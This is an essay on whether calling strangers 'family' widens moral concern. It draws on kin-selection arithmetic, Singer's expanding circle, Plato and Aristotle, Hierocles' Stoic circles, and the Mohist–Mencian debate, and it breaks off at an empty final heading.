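# Kinship Metaphors in Universalist Ethics: Does Calling Everyone Family Widen Moral Concern?

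## Kin feeling, the moral circle and what a kinship metaphor claims

A kinship metaphor applies a family word, such as "brother", "mother" or "family", to people or beings who are not close relatives. Stoic philosophers, Christian and Muslim teachers, Indian and Chinese moralists, campaigners against slavery and the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights have all used such words or argued over them, usually to persuade people to treat strangers better. The metaphor draws its force from kin sentiment, the affection and readiness to help that people usually feel towards close relatives. A speaker who calls a foreigner "brother" hopes that listeners will feel some of this sentiment towards the foreigner.

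Whether calling everyone family widens moral concern is open to dispute. Universalism, the view that we owe moral concern to every person whatever their relation to us, is in tension with kin feeling, which singles out a few people. Family language might widen concern, but it might also weaken kin feeling or leave people as parochial as before, with concern that stops at their own family, group or nation. To judge between these possibilities, it helps to know why people give relatives special care.

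### Why relatives get special care

Biologists define altruism by its effects, whatever the motive. *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019) reports a definition in which an altruist reduces its own lifetime fitness (roughly, the number of offspring it leaves) and benefits another individual. This makes altruism a puzzle for the theory of natural selection. Animals that behave this way should leave fewer offspring than animals that don't, so a gene that disposes its carriers to help should die out.

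The British biologist W. D. Hamilton offered a solution in the 1960s. Relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene, so a gene can spread through the offspring of relatives its carrier helps. The philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) gives the fraction of genes that relatives share: half for parent and child, half on average for full siblings, a quarter for an aunt and her niece, and an eighth for first cousins. Birch and Okasha (2015) repeat a quip that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly made before the theory existed: "I would lay down my life for two brothers or eight cousins."

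Hamilton's rule puts this into symbols. A gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the one who receives help, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the two are to share a gene than two members of the population picked at random. Suppose that an act costs the helper one offspring and gives the recipient three. For a full sibling r is 0.5, and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the gene spreads. For a niece, 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and it does not. For a stranger r is 0, so no benefit, however large, would be enough.

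Singer claims only that animals behave roughly as if they knew these fractions, without calculating them. He gives the example of African wild dogs that risked their lives against a cheetah for a pup that was at most their nephew. Human kinship follows genes even more loosely. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected to biological accounts of the family, arguing that many societies count some people as kin who are not blood relatives and leave out some who are. Singer replies that blood and recognised kinship still overlap considerably, which is all the theory needs. Calling someone family could not change kin feeling that followed genes exactly, but if kin feeling had nothing to do with genes, there would be little reason to expect the family to come first almost everywhere.

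Biologists still disagree about how much Hamilton's theory explains. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked its value in *Nature*, and 137 biologists signed a single reply. In 2019 Woodford saw no settled consensus. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, points out that the most general version of Hamilton's rule is so abstract that it also covers cases without kinship. The arithmetic of r is less disputed than the theory's explanatory value.

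### Why common ancestry does not favour universal altruism

All human beings descend from common ancestors and have most of their genes in common. It is tempting to conclude that evolution should have made us altruistic towards everybody. Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, lists this inference among his twelve. The mistake lies in taking r for the raw share of genes in common, when r is a comparison with the average. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give the formula:

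r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Relatedness is r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), where Q is the chance that two individuals share the gene in question and Q̄ is the same chance for two random members of the population. If Q̄ is 0.2, full siblings have a half chance of having inherited the same copy from a parent, and otherwise they are no more likely to share the gene than two random people. So Q = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and r = (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. For a random stranger, Q is 0.2 and r = 0.

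If everyone were far more alike, with Q̄ at 0.99, siblings would rise to 0.995 and strangers to 0.99, but r would still be 0.5 for siblings and 0 for strangers. However much the members of a species have in common, the average member has a relatedness of zero, and Lehtonen and Schwanz (2018) note in *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* that population size makes no difference. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, take a different approach and also find that r is 0 when individuals meet at random.

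Counting gene copies shows why. If a population's size stays constant, extra offspring in one place mean fewer elsewhere. When the helper loses one offspring and the stranger gains three, the surplus of two displaces two others. With Q̄ at 0.2, the helper's gene loses 1 copy, gains 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 through the stranger, and loses 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 among the displaced, for a net loss of 0.8. If the recipient is a sibling, the gene gains 1.8 copies through the recipient instead of 0.6, for a net gain of 0.4. Help to a stranger mostly benefits other versions of the gene, in proportion to how common they already are.

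Krupp and Maciejewski extend this in a way that challenges the idea that benevolence comes naturally to a village of cousins. In their model, r depends on how related the helper is to the recipient compared with those against whom the helper's family competes. If helper and recipient both stay among equally close kin, with Q at 0.8 throughout, r falls to zero and selection favours no sacrifice, even between close relatives. Relatedness can also be negative. An individual surrounded by kin (0.8) who meets a non-relative (0) has an r of −4 towards that outsider, and selection can then favour harming the outsider even if the individual loses up to four times as much fitness as the outsider does. These results concern idealised populations and can't be applied directly to human hatreds, but they show that the quantity biologists use to explain special care for relatives can also explain hostility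 to everyone else.

It is true that "we are all related", but this gives no evolutionary reason to care for strangers. That is not an argument against caring for them. Selection can favor helping in other ways, such as through reciprocal altruism, in which those who give help later receive it. If concern for all humanity exists, it comes from something other than common ancestry.

### The moral circle and what widens it

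Writers on ethics often picture the beings whose interests a person or society takes into account as a moral circle, with the family at the centre and rings of neighbours, compatriots and foreigners around it. The image owes much to the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky, whose *History of European Morals* supplies the epigraph of Singer's book. Lecky thought that morals develop in the same direction in different ages, even though their standards differ. He described benevolent affections that at one time "embrace merely the family", then widen to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals.

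While Lecky described change over centuries, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in a passage Singer also quotes, described the rings as a respectable Victorian saw them at one time: most kindness to parents, spouse and children, less to other kin, then benefactors and friends, neighbours, fellow countrymen, people of one's own race, and human beings at large. This is graded love, the view that one should care for everyone but more for those who are closer. Sidgwick was reporting common opinion rather than endorsing it, and Singer finds that it still fits how people behave, apart from the open racial ranking.

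In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin proposed how the moral circle could widen. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* (2021), which updates his account, divides it into four stages. First, animals that live together acquire social instincts, above all sympathy, because communities with many sympathetic members raise more young. Second, some of these animals become able to remember having put appetite before sympathy, and in humans the regret that follows is conscience. Third, language lets a community state what it expects of its members, who comply to avoid shame. Fourth, as tribes merge into nations, reason widens sympathy further. Darwin wrote that the simplest reasoning leads each person to extend his sympathies to fellow citizens he has never met, and after that "there is only an artificial barrier" between him and the people of all nations and races. He went on to include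 animals. Once a few people honour and practise this wider sympathy, it passes to the young by instruction and example and eventually becomes part of public opinion.

Darwin extends sympathy from the nation to all humanity without claiming that people are kin. The barrier between the two is artificial because strangers abroad are as fit for sympathy as strangers at home, who are equally unknown. Family words could still be used afterwards to teach this conclusion to people who have not reasoned their way to it.

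Singer gives reason a still larger part. His argument starts in a small group whose members must justify their conduct to one another. A woman who takes other people's nuts but lets nobody take hers has to explain why the cases differ. "Because it benefits me" will persuade no one. "Because I am the best warrior" at least has the right form, since it would entitle any equally good warrior to the same share. To justify herself, she must therefore treat her own interests, and those of her kin and village, as some among many. If "because they are mine" doesn't justify favoring some interests within a society, it is hard to see how it could between societies. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator. People who start reasoning to settle a local quarrel may find that they can consistently stop only at equal consideration for all human beings, and then for every creature that can feel pleasure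 or pain.

Special obligations are duties owed to particular people because of a relation to them. This scheme keeps these duties in a reduced form. A parent may put her children first, as long as she accepts that other parents' duties to their children matter just as much.

Singer cites Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in the United States as historical support. Myrdal observed that in open argument people kept appealing to principles that covered all human beings, because all sides shared them, and that narrower local values lost ground as a result. This is a good illustration, but Singer chose it because it fits, and an argument that people cannot consistently reject may still fail to move them. In Singer's own example of famine relief, people who accept that a starving foreigner's life matters send fifty dollars and spend more than that on a holiday.

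The kinship metaphor is an attempt to close this gap between what people accept and what they do by supplying the missing warmth. Although Singer rests his whole case on reason, he uses the metaphor himself when he discusses the grain that wealthy countries feed to livestock, asking what kind of brother would waste so much food while his siblings go hungry.

Some writers, whom their critics Buchanan and Powell call "evoconservatives", doubt that argument or rhetoric can extend concern much beyond the group. As Buchanan and Powell summarise the view, human morality evolved to make cooperation work inside groups that competed with other groups, and this origin strongly limits how inclusive people can become. The view has some merit. Singer himself observes that altruism within a group would last best alongside some hostility to outsiders, since newcomers who took help without giving any would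 otherwise undermine it.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, answer that the limit has already been passed. They list four features of present-day morality that the evolutionary story doesn't predict:

- Many people think cruelty wrongs the animals themselves, and support costly laws against it.
- Many hold that a moral rule must apply to everyone alike, whatever their race, sex or religion.
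- Human rights law recognises claims that people have simply as human beings.
- Societies spend heavily on people, such as the severely disabled, who can neither threaten others nor repay them.

The first of these scruples would have put early groups that lived by hunting and herding at a serious disadvantage. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that wider concern is now advantageous, because the poor and oppressed have the technical means to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell reply that the poor still bear most of the harm from global inequality, and that animals cannot retaliate at all. They add that even if Kitcher were right, concern would depend on circumstances that people can change, which would not strengthen the case for a fixed limit.

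The reply succeeds against the claim that inclusive morality is impossible. It is less convincing about how deep the change goes, since laws and treaties can change before feelings do, and the gains may not last. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence*, which counts democracy among the results of wider concern, reports that in 2019 democracies were no longer a majority of the world's countries, for the first time since 2001. The reply also gives little support to family language in particular, because the grounds for human rights that Buchanan and Powell discuss are dignity, practical rationality and the ability to give and accept reasons, not kinship.

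### What a kinship metaphor carries

Somebody who says "that stranger is your brother" may be making several claims at once. The speaker may mean that the two share ancestors or a god who made them, or that the listener ought to feel towards the stranger some of what he feels for his actual brother. The speaker may also mean that the listener has duties to the stranger, such as sharing food, giving shelter or refusing to enslave him, which can be performed without any warmth. The phrase can also imply rank, which is easy to overlook because "brother" sounds like a word between equals. Families are seldom equal. Elder brothers often outrank younger ones, and a ruler who calls his subjects children promises them care and expects to be obeyed. The word can also rank people by leaving some out, and Singer remarks on the male bias now apparent in the eighteenth-century appeal to "brotherhood".

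These parts can occur separately. People can share ancestry without being inclined to help one another, as the arithmetic of r shows, and an adopted child receives the affection and the duties without the descent. So two people who disagree over whether humanity is a family may have different parts of the claim in mind, and evidence against one part may not count against the others.

Critics raise two objections. The dilution objection, which goes back to Aristotle's criticism of Plato, is that kin feeling and kin duties weaken as more people are counted as kin. The exclusion objection is that a brotherhood always marks some people as not brothers.

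The exclusion objection draws on a law in the Hebrew Bible that Singer quotes. An Israelite whose brother falls into poverty and sells himself to him must not make him work as a slave. But Israelites may keep slaves from the surrounding nations permanently and leave them to their sons. "Brother" in this law means any fellow Israelite, including one who is not a close relative, so the word extends protection beyond the household but not beyond the people of Israel.

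It would be easy to see both objections in the formula for r, where closeness is always closeness compared with an average and a population made up entirely of equal kin has no kin in it. But the formula describes the spread of genes. Whether affection thins out when people apply a family word to millions, and whether "brother" needs an outsider to mean anything, are questions about human psychology and history, and only the record of how people have used such words can settle them. Five questions bring out what any given use amounts to:

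1. Who counts as kin: fellow citizens, fellow believers, all human beings, all living things?
2. On what ground: shared ancestry, a common creator, a shared capacity such as reason, or a decision to treat one another as family?
3. What do people owe to those they call kin, and do they owe it equally to all of them?
4. Who is left out, whether by an explicit rule or by the choice of word?
5. What evidence is there of conduct, such as laws changed, money given, or strangers fed and sheltered, as distinct from evidence that people admired the phrase?

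## Greek and Stoic proposals to widen the use of family names

Two ancient plans extend the use of family names beyond the household. In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BCE, Plato describes an ideal city whose rulers and soldiers give up separate families and form a single one. Hierocles, a Stoic philosopher of the second century CE, leaves families as they are and asks each person to bring more distant people closer by degrees. The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BCE, held that virtue is the only good. Aristotle's criticism of Plato predates Hierocles, but it is useful for testing both plans.

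### Plato's common family

In Book V of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes that the guardians, the class that rules and defends the city, have spouses and children in common. Couples have no private households, and parents do not know which children are theirs. The rulers pair men and women by lot at festivals, and secretly rig the lots so that the best have the most children. Officials take the babies to a nursery, where mothers come to breastfeed and staff make sure that none recognises her own child.

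Since nobody knows their relatives, Socrates assigns family words by date of birth. A man calls "son" or "daughter" every child born in the seventh or tenth month after he became a bridegroom, and they call him father. Their children are his grandchildren. People born while the same group of mothers and fathers was having children call one another brother and sister. Guardians therefore always have a family word for one another.

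The aim is to unite the city. Socrates thinks that a city is united when its people feel pleasure and pain at the same events, and divided when one household mourns what leaves the next indifferent. In the best city most people say "mine" of the same things, so the whole city feels one citizen's injury as a person feels a hurt finger. Socrates and his companion Glaucon agree that it would be ridiculous to use the family names without acting on them, so the law also requires respect, obedience and care for everybody called father. Socrates expects this to stop young guardians from hitting older ones, partly out of shame at striking a possible father and partly out of fear that others will defend him as his sons and brothers.

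In Plato's Republic, only the guardians belong to the shared family. Book III extends a looser kinship to all citizens through a myth that they are brothers born from the earth. But in the myth, the god who shaped them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron and bronze into farmers and craftsmen, so the story supports rank as well as brotherhood. Beyond the city, Socrates counts only Greeks as one another's kin and calls non-Greeks their natural enemies. He wants the guardians not to enslave defeated Greeks or burn their houses, and to treat non-Greeks as Greeks currently treat each other. The exclusion objection applies directly to this plan.

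### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle answers Plato's proposal in Book II of the *Politics*, chapters 3 and 4. He begins by pointing out that the word "all" is ambiguous. If all the guardians call a boy "mine", each may mean it singly, as a parent does now, or they may mean it jointly, as the members of a club might speak of its funds. Aristotle says it would be a fine thing if each guardian meant it singly, but that this is impossible. They could mean it jointly, but he thinks that would do nothing for harmony.

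Aristotle also argues that people take least care of what they share with the largest number, because each supposes that somebody else is seeing to it. In the same way, he says, many servants sometimes do the work of a household worse than a few. In Plato's city each man would have a thousand sons, each of them just as much the son of any other man, so all the fathers would neglect them equally. A man who said "my son is doing well" would be claiming only a thousandth share in the boy. Even that would be doubtful, since he could not know whether he had ever had a child or whether it had survived.

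Under ordinary family arrangements, one man calls a boy his son, another calls the same boy his brother or cousin, and others know him as an in-law or a member of their clan. Each has a definite tie to him. Aristotle concludes that it is better to be somebody's real cousin than a son in Plato's sense.

Aristotle also doubts that parentage could be kept secret, since children look like their parents. Travellers told of people in Libya who had wives in common and assigned the children by resemblance. If parentage did stay secret, he expects more violence within families, because people who didn't know their fathers would be more likely to assault or kill them. They would also be unable to perform the customary rites of atonement afterwards. Socrates had predicted that shame would prevent such violence.

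The best-known part of Aristotle's reply is about affection. He agrees that friendship is the greatest good a city can have, because it prevents civil strife. But he thinks the feeling behind "father" and "son" would vanish in the common family, just as a little sweet wine leaves no taste in a lot of water. People care for something mainly because it is their own and precious to them, and neither would be true of a child in the common family. He adds that the scheme would suit the farmers better than the guardians, since subjects with weaker friendships are easier to keep obedient.

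Aristotle's objections are predictions, since nobody had tried Plato's arrangement, and some are stronger than others. The wine comparison treats affection as a fixed quantity that thins as it spreads, but it is not clear that parents of four love each child a quarter as much as they would an only child. The argument from neglect does not need this assumption, because a thousand fathers could all be fond of a boy and still leave him unfed, each trusting the others to feed him. Both arguments depend on Plato's guardians not knowing who their real relatives are, so they would be much weaker against a plan that let them know.

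### Regarding others as one's own

The Stoics approached the matter through *oikeiōsis*, the process of coming to regard something as one's own. The word comes from *oikos*, "house". Klein explains in *The Stoic Argument from Oikeiōsis* that the related adjective applies to whatever belongs to someone, either by kinship, as family does, or by possession, as property does. Scholars translate the noun as "appropriation", "affiliation" or "familiarity", but none of these quite covers its meaning.

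The Stoics held that an animal perceives itself from birth, and that with this perception comes attachment to its own body and way of life, so that it seeks what preserves it and avoids what harms it. Attachment to offspring comes next. Cicero, the Roman orator, summarised the Stoic reasoning in 45 BCE, in a passage that Sorabji (2024) translates in *An Application of Social oikeiōsis (Affiliation) to Other Humans*. According to this reasoning, nature gave animals bodies made for procreation, and it would be inconsistent to do that without also making them love their young. From this love grows a natural fellowship among human beings, so that being human is reason enough for a person not to be regarded as alien by another.

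The last step is hard to follow, because an animal that wants to survive and loves its young has no obvious reason to care about foreigners. Klein reports no consensus on how, or even whether, the Stoics fitted self-concern and concern for everyone into one account. Zamora Calvo (2017), in *Los estoicos y la cuestión de la familiaridad (οἰκείωσις)*, calls it a paradox that love of the human race should arise from love of self. Hierocles mainly offers a practice, similar to the Chinese philosopher Mencius's advice to extend outwards the care people already feel at home.

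### Hierocles' circles and his two instructions

The practice comes from a treatise on how to behave towards relatives. The treatise is lost, but Stobaeus, who compiled an anthology of Greek writing in about the fifth century CE, copied out a passage. Ramelli (2009), in *Hierocles the Stoic*, prints it with an English translation by David Konstan. Hierocles imagines each person at the centre of ten circles:

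1. the person's own mind, with the body and whatever serves the body
2. parents, siblings, wife and children
3. uncles, aunts, grandparents, nephews, nieces and cousins
4. all other relatives
5. members of the same deme, or local district
6. members of the same tribe, a larger division of the citizens
7. fellow citizens
8. people of neighbouring cities
9. people of the same ethnicity
10. the whole human race

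Hierocles first tells his readers to draw the circles in towards the centre by constantly trying to move people from each circle into the one inside it. He says one should honour uncles and cousins much as one honours parents and siblings, and remoter relatives much as one honours uncles and cousins. He admits that distance in blood "will subtract something of goodwill", but he asks for effort against this and thinks that a person who shortens the distance will arrive at a fair measure.

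Hierocles' second instruction is to call cousins "brothers", uncles "fathers" and aunts "mothers", and to call more distant relatives "uncles", "nephews" or "cousins" according to their age. He says that using these names shows relatives that one cares about them and stirs the speaker to pull the circles in further. So he expected the names to produce some of the family feeling that Plato had tried to create by law and by hiding who people's parents were.

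Suppose Dion, an Athenian, follows both instructions. He has a brother Theon, an uncle Philon, a cousin Lysis and a second cousin Kleon, who is about his age. Straton lives in his deme, and Mithres is a Persian he has never met. Hierocles gives no numbers, but for illustration we can count each circle as one step farther from Dion than the last and assume that his efforts halve every distance.

| Person | Relation to Dion | Steps away before | Steps away after | What Dion calls him |
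|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theon | brother | 1 | 0.5 | brother |
| Philon | uncle | 2 | 1 | father |
| Lysis | cousin | 2 | 1 | brother |
| Kleon | second cousin | 3 | 1.5 | cousin |
| Straton | same deme | 4 | 2 | no new name |
| Mithres | foreigner | 9 | 4.5 | no new name |

Lysis is now as close to Dion as Theon used to be, and is called a brother to match. But Theon has moved closer too, so the order of closeness has not changed. Hierocles supports Theon's move in another extract, where he tells his readers to think of brothers as parts of themselves, like their eyes and hands. Mithres ends up about as close as a member of Dion's deme or tribe was before, which is a large change for a Persian, though he is still last.

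Hierocles distinguishes even between relatives who are equally close. Mothers and their relatives should get more love, and fathers and their relatives more honour. Hill (2021) reads his circles as a picture of common-sense graded love, an idea that returned to politics in 2025 in a quarrel over the proper order of Christian love. That reading fits the circles as Hierocles first describes them, but it leaves out his instruction to shrink them.

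### Did Hierocles tell people to call strangers brothers?

In a popular version of the advice, Hierocles tells his students to call strangers "brother". Philopedia's *Hierocles the Stoic*, an unsigned reference page, makes the milder claim that he recommended addressing fellow citizens as "kinsmen". Neither recommendation is in the passage that Stobaeus preserved, where everyone who gets a new name is already a relative. The treatise itself was about relatives. The older translation in What Is Stoicism's *What Are The Circles Of Concern?* agrees with Konstan's on who gets the new names. A few words are missing from the Greek, but they belong to an example in the first instruction, and the sentence about names is complete. Hierocles may have gone further in a part now lost, though no surviving evidence suggests it.

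Hierocles' first instruction covers all ten circles and the second, about names, follows directly, so readers mistakenly extend the names to the outer circles too. Epoché Magazine presumes that people who are used to calling an uncle "father" can go on to welcome strangers more warmly, which is a reasonable guess about where the exercise leads. It also quotes Hierocles as saying that people are a great benefit to one another across enormous distances, and takes this to mean humanity in general, but in the extract he is talking about brothers.

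Hierocles writes about strangers without using kinship words. He tells masters to treat a slave as they would want to be treated if their positions were reversed. He says that people are naturally eager to make friends with anybody. When a man swore revenge on Socrates, Socrates answered that he would die if he could not make the man his friend, and Hierocles praises him for this. He also writes that reason "appropriates strangers and those wholly unrelated to us by blood".

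### Does the dilution objection reach Hierocles?

Much of Aristotle's case does not apply to Hierocles' proposal. Dion knows who Theon is, so nobody gives up a definite brother for a thousandth share in many. The "brother" he gains is also a real cousin, the relation Aristotle preferred. Hierocles warns against neglecting our closest relatives too. He says it is complete madness to work at forming family bonds with people who have no natural affection for us while ignoring the brothers nature has provided.

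According to Epoché Magazine, Julia Annas, a historian of ancient ethics, strongly doubts that calling an uncle "father" would bring him as close as a father, and suggests that feelings for both men might weaken instead. Hierocles offers no evidence that the names work as he says. Sorabji notes that people in India may call cousins brothers, and that people in England may call a kind, unrelated older woman "Auntie". These customs show that people can use such words without forgetting who their closest relatives are, but not that the words make people help each other more. Sorabji doubts that exercises of this kind produced the neighbourly help he saw during Covid, although he thinks that attention to the outer circles might have helped legislators prepare for the pandemic.

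The order of the circles does not settle every decision either. Cicero's *On Duties*, which draws on an earlier Stoic work, reserves the greatest kindness for those closest to us but lets the occasion change who comes first. For example, a man should help his neighbour before his brother at harvest time, but defend his brother before his neighbour in court. Cicero's concern extends to all humanity, but he mostly limits help for complete strangers to what the giver can share without loss, such as running water, a light from one's fire and honest advice.

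### The objection from unequal attachment

An anonymous follower of Plato, whose commentary on the dialogue *Theaetetus* survives on papyrus, asked whether attachment of this kind could support justice. Zamora Calvo dates the commentary to perhaps the last decades BCE, so its target is earlier Stoics rather than Hierocles. The commentator accepts that people care for their neighbours as well as themselves, but he objects that attachment varies in strength and presents the Stoics with a dilemma.

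The commentator argues that the Stoics cannot base justice on attachment to others. If they say a man is as attached to himself as to the remotest Mysian (Mysia, in what is now north-western Turkey, was proverbially out of the way), they secure justice, but everyone knows from experience that the claim is false. A man is not equally attached even to the parts of his own body, since he minds losing an eye more than a finger, and a finger more than his hair. If they admit that he is more attached to himself, they can explain kindness towards others, but not justice in a shipwreck that only one of two people can survive, because each person's stronger attachment to himself will win. In the commentator's view, Plato avoided this problem by basing justice on becoming like god.

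Hierocles' method puts him on the second side of the dilemma. However hard Dion tries to shrink the circles, Mithres is still further from him than Theon is, and Theon is still further than Dion is from himself. If justice requires equal attachment, shrinking the circles will never produce justice.

A Stoic could reply that justice does not depend on how strong an attachment is. A speaker at the *Workshop in Ancient Philosophy* (2025) at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy distinguished two Stoic accounts of concern for others, one based on love of oneself and the other on love of reason as such, and traced both to Plato's *Republic*. The first account seems hard to defend against the commentator's objection. On the second, I ought to value my reason in myself, and the Mysian has reason too, so his distance gives me no ground for treating him unjustly. The Stoic can then grant that feelings vary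 and let the order of the circles govern affection and particular duties.

Some Stoics did reason this way about shipwrecks. Cicero reports that Hecato of Rhodes, a Stoic writing around 100 BCE, imagined two wise men in the sea with one plank between them. Neither should snatch the plank or give his own life extra weight because it is his. The one whose life matters less, for his own sake or for his country's, should give way, and if their lives matter equally, they should settle it as if by lot. The example covers only wise people, however, whom the Stoics thought extremely rare.

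Hierocles draws on both accounts. He thinks reason lets people make strangers their own, but the benefit he mentions is gaining allies, because he sees life as a long war against circumstances, bad luck and other people's vice. A person who befriends the Mysian for that reason still puts himself at the centre, and the commentator could fairly ask what happens when the Mysian is no use as an ally.

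## Chinese debates over loving everyone as family

Chinese philosophers argued over the same problem between the late fifth and late fourth centuries BCE. Mozi and his followers, the Mohists, held that people should care for other families as they do for their own. Mencius, a follower of Confucius, answered that care starts with one's own family and spreads outwards. The debate revived in the eleventh century, when one Confucian wrote that all people are brothers and sisters and another worried that this was Mohism.

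### Mozi's case for impartial care

Mozi, who taught around 430 BCE, blamed the wars, robberies and family quarrels of his time on *bie* ("partiality" or "exclusion"), because people favoured their own state, clan or person and injured others. His remedy was *jian ai*. Many translators write "universal love", but Chris Fraser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*, prefers "inclusive care", because *ai* in these texts usually means a dispassionate concern for somebody's welfare. Mozi's fullest argument is in chapter 16 of the *Mozi*, which W. P. Mei translates in the Chinese Text Project's *兼愛下*. He argues there that if people regarded other states and houses as they regard their own, nobody would attack them, old people without wives or children would have support, and orphans would have someone to bring them up.

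Mozi uses the family as a measure of how well to treat others, but he does not claim that people are related. His reason for treating them that well is that everybody would be better off.

Mozi's critics asked whether impartial care was of any use, and he answered with a story. A man is putting on armour for a battle he may not survive, or leaving on an embassy to a distant state, and must entrust his family to one of two friends. The partial friend says he cannot care for a friend as he does for himself, or for a friend's parents as his own. He does not feed his friend when he is hungry or bury him when he dies. The impartial friend does the opposite. Mozi thinks nobody is foolish enough to choose the partial friend, so people who argue against impartial care contradict themselves when they choose. He tells a parallel story about choosing between two rulers during an epidemic.

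The partial friend is a caricature because he gives his friend nothing. The argument omits the man who loves his own parents most but still feeds his friend's parents. Fraser calls this a false dilemma. The argument counts against caring nothing for others, but it doesn't settle how much one has to care.

It is also doubtful that the traveller wants strict impartiality. Suppose the caretaker has food for four, and the traveller's family of four lives beside four equally hungry strangers. An impartial caretaker would give the family half the food, while one who was partial to his friends would give the family all of it, so the traveller would do better to choose the partial one.

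Even a traveller who prefers the impartial friend has shown only how he wants other people to behave, and he could want this while favouring his own family. Fraser explains that the Mohists saw the choice as one between ways of life for a whole society, so on their view anyone who prefers impartiality in others is committed to it himself. Someone who doesn't share this assumption can refuse the conclusion.

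Other critics said that impartial care would harm one's own parents. Mozi replied that a filial son wants other people to love his parents, and that he should love theirs first because people repay kindness. This works only where people do repay it. According to the blog post *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, the philosopher Hui-chieh Loy raises a different difficulty, that being filial is not simply a matter of how much one benefits or harms one's parents. Bryan Van Norden, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mencius*, thinks Mozi envisaged a society where young people show everyone of their parents' generation the same devotion. This is close to Plato's common family, except that children in Mozi's society know who their parents are.

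Critics said that impartial care was as impossible as jumping over a river while carrying Mount Tai. Mozi answered that the ancient sage-kings had practised it, and that rulers had persuaded people to do harder things. King Ling of Chu liked slender waists, and his subjects ate one meal a day until they had to lean on walls to walk. Mozi expected that if rulers encouraged impartial care with rewards and punishments, people would take to it as naturally as fire rises and water runs down. One of his historical examples is the sage-king Yu's war against the prince of the Miao, who Yu said deserved Heaven's punishment. Mozi counts the war as impartial care because Yu fought for the world's benefit and not his own.

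In practice the Mohists asked for less than their slogan suggests. Fraser finds that their concrete examples amount to not harming others, being a good father, son or brother, helping friends and neighbours, and supporting people who have no family. Later Mohists made this explicit by teaching that we should care equally for everyone but do more for those close to us. There is also some evidence that Mohists acted on their teaching, since some specialised in defensive warfare and risked their lives for strangers by hurrying to cities under attack.

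### Mencius and the man without a father

The fourth-century BCE philosopher Mencius complained that the doctrines of Mozi and the egoist Yang Zhu filled the world. He said that Yang's teaching amounts to having no ruler and Mozi's to having no father, and that to have neither is to be an animal (*Mencius* 3B9, quoted in Van Norden's "Mencius" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*).

Mencius's charge that Mozi's impartial care denies one's father is unfair as an account of Mozi's aims, because Mozi wanted sons to be filial and left households as they were. It makes better sense as a claim about what a father is. If I regard my friend's father exactly as I regard my own, nobody has the special place in my life that a father has. Aristotle makes a similar point about Plato's guardians, but they did not know who their fathers were. Mencius has to show that equal regard alone destroys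 the relation, which is hard to show of Mohists who in practice did more for their own parents.

### The child at the well and the king's ox

Mencius's alternative begins, in 2A6, with a feeling that doesn't depend on kinship. He says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not to please the parents, to win praise or because the child's cries were unpleasant. He claims only that everyone would have this feeling, not that everyone would try to help. He calls such reactions "sprouts", which people have by nature but which are weak and irregular until developed.

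The Chinese Text Project's *梁惠王上*, in James Legge's translation, includes a conversation with King Xuan of Qi (1A7) that shows how Mencius thinks this happens. The king once saw a man leading an ox to slaughter so that its blood could consecrate a bell. He couldn't bear its frightened look, like that of an innocent person going to execution, and told the man to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was being stingy. Mencius says the king acted from kindness, and spared the ox and not the sheep because he had seen only the ox.

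Mencius then asks why this kindness does not reach the king's own people, who suffer from his wars. A man who can lift a huge weight cannot claim to be unable to lift a feather. Like Mozi's critics, Mencius uses the image of jumping over the north sea with Mount Tai under one's arm. That is truly impossible, but the king's task is more like breaking off a branch for an elder, which he can do but does not. Mencius tells him to treat the elders of his own family as elders deserve and extend this to the elders of other families, and to do the same for the young. He says a ruler who extends his kindness in this way can protect everyone within the four seas, while one who does not cannot protect even his wife and children.

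Van Norden breaks the process into steps. The person starts from a case in which he already notices suffering, feels compassion and acts, as the king did with the ox. He then recognises that a neglected case is similar in the respect that matters, comes to feel the same about it, and finally acts the same way.

### Yi Zhi and the ranking of affection

In 3A5 Mencius argues, through an intermediary, with a Mohist called Yi Zhi. Mohists favoured cheap funerals, yet Yi had buried his parents lavishly, and Mencius accused him of serving them in a way that Mohists despised. Yi replied that Confucians themselves praise ancient rulers for watching over the people as they would an infant. He took this to mean that love has no degrees, although its practice begins with one's parents.

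Mencius asks whether Yi really believes that a man loves his brother's child no more than a neighbour's baby. He accuses Yi of relying on one special feature of the infant, that it is not to blame when it crawls towards a well. Any infant in danger alarms us, whoever its parents are, but Mencius thinks it does not follow that we love all infants equally. He adds that Heaven gives things one root, while Yi gives them two.

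Interpreters disagree about what the "two roots" are in Mencius's objection to the Mohists. Van Norden takes them to be Heaven, which gave people stronger feelings for their relatives, and a doctrine that requires people to go against those feelings. *Normative Theory in the Mencius*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, takes the objection to be that Mohists embraced both particular and universal attitudes. On that reading, Mencius seems open to his own objection, because he says elsewhere that the core of benevolence is serving one's parents, yet he also describes compassion for any child about to fall into a well.

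In passage 7A45, Mencius ranks the gentleman's concern in three degrees, with affection for kin first, humaneness to people in general second, and sparing use of animals and things last. The word for "sparing" is *ai*, the Mohists' word for care, so Mencius gives the lowest rank to the term that Mozi wanted to apply to everyone. He also reserves affection for relatives. He wants other people's elders treated well, but he doesn't ask anyone to call them father or to feel that they are.

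### What carries care outwards, and where it stops

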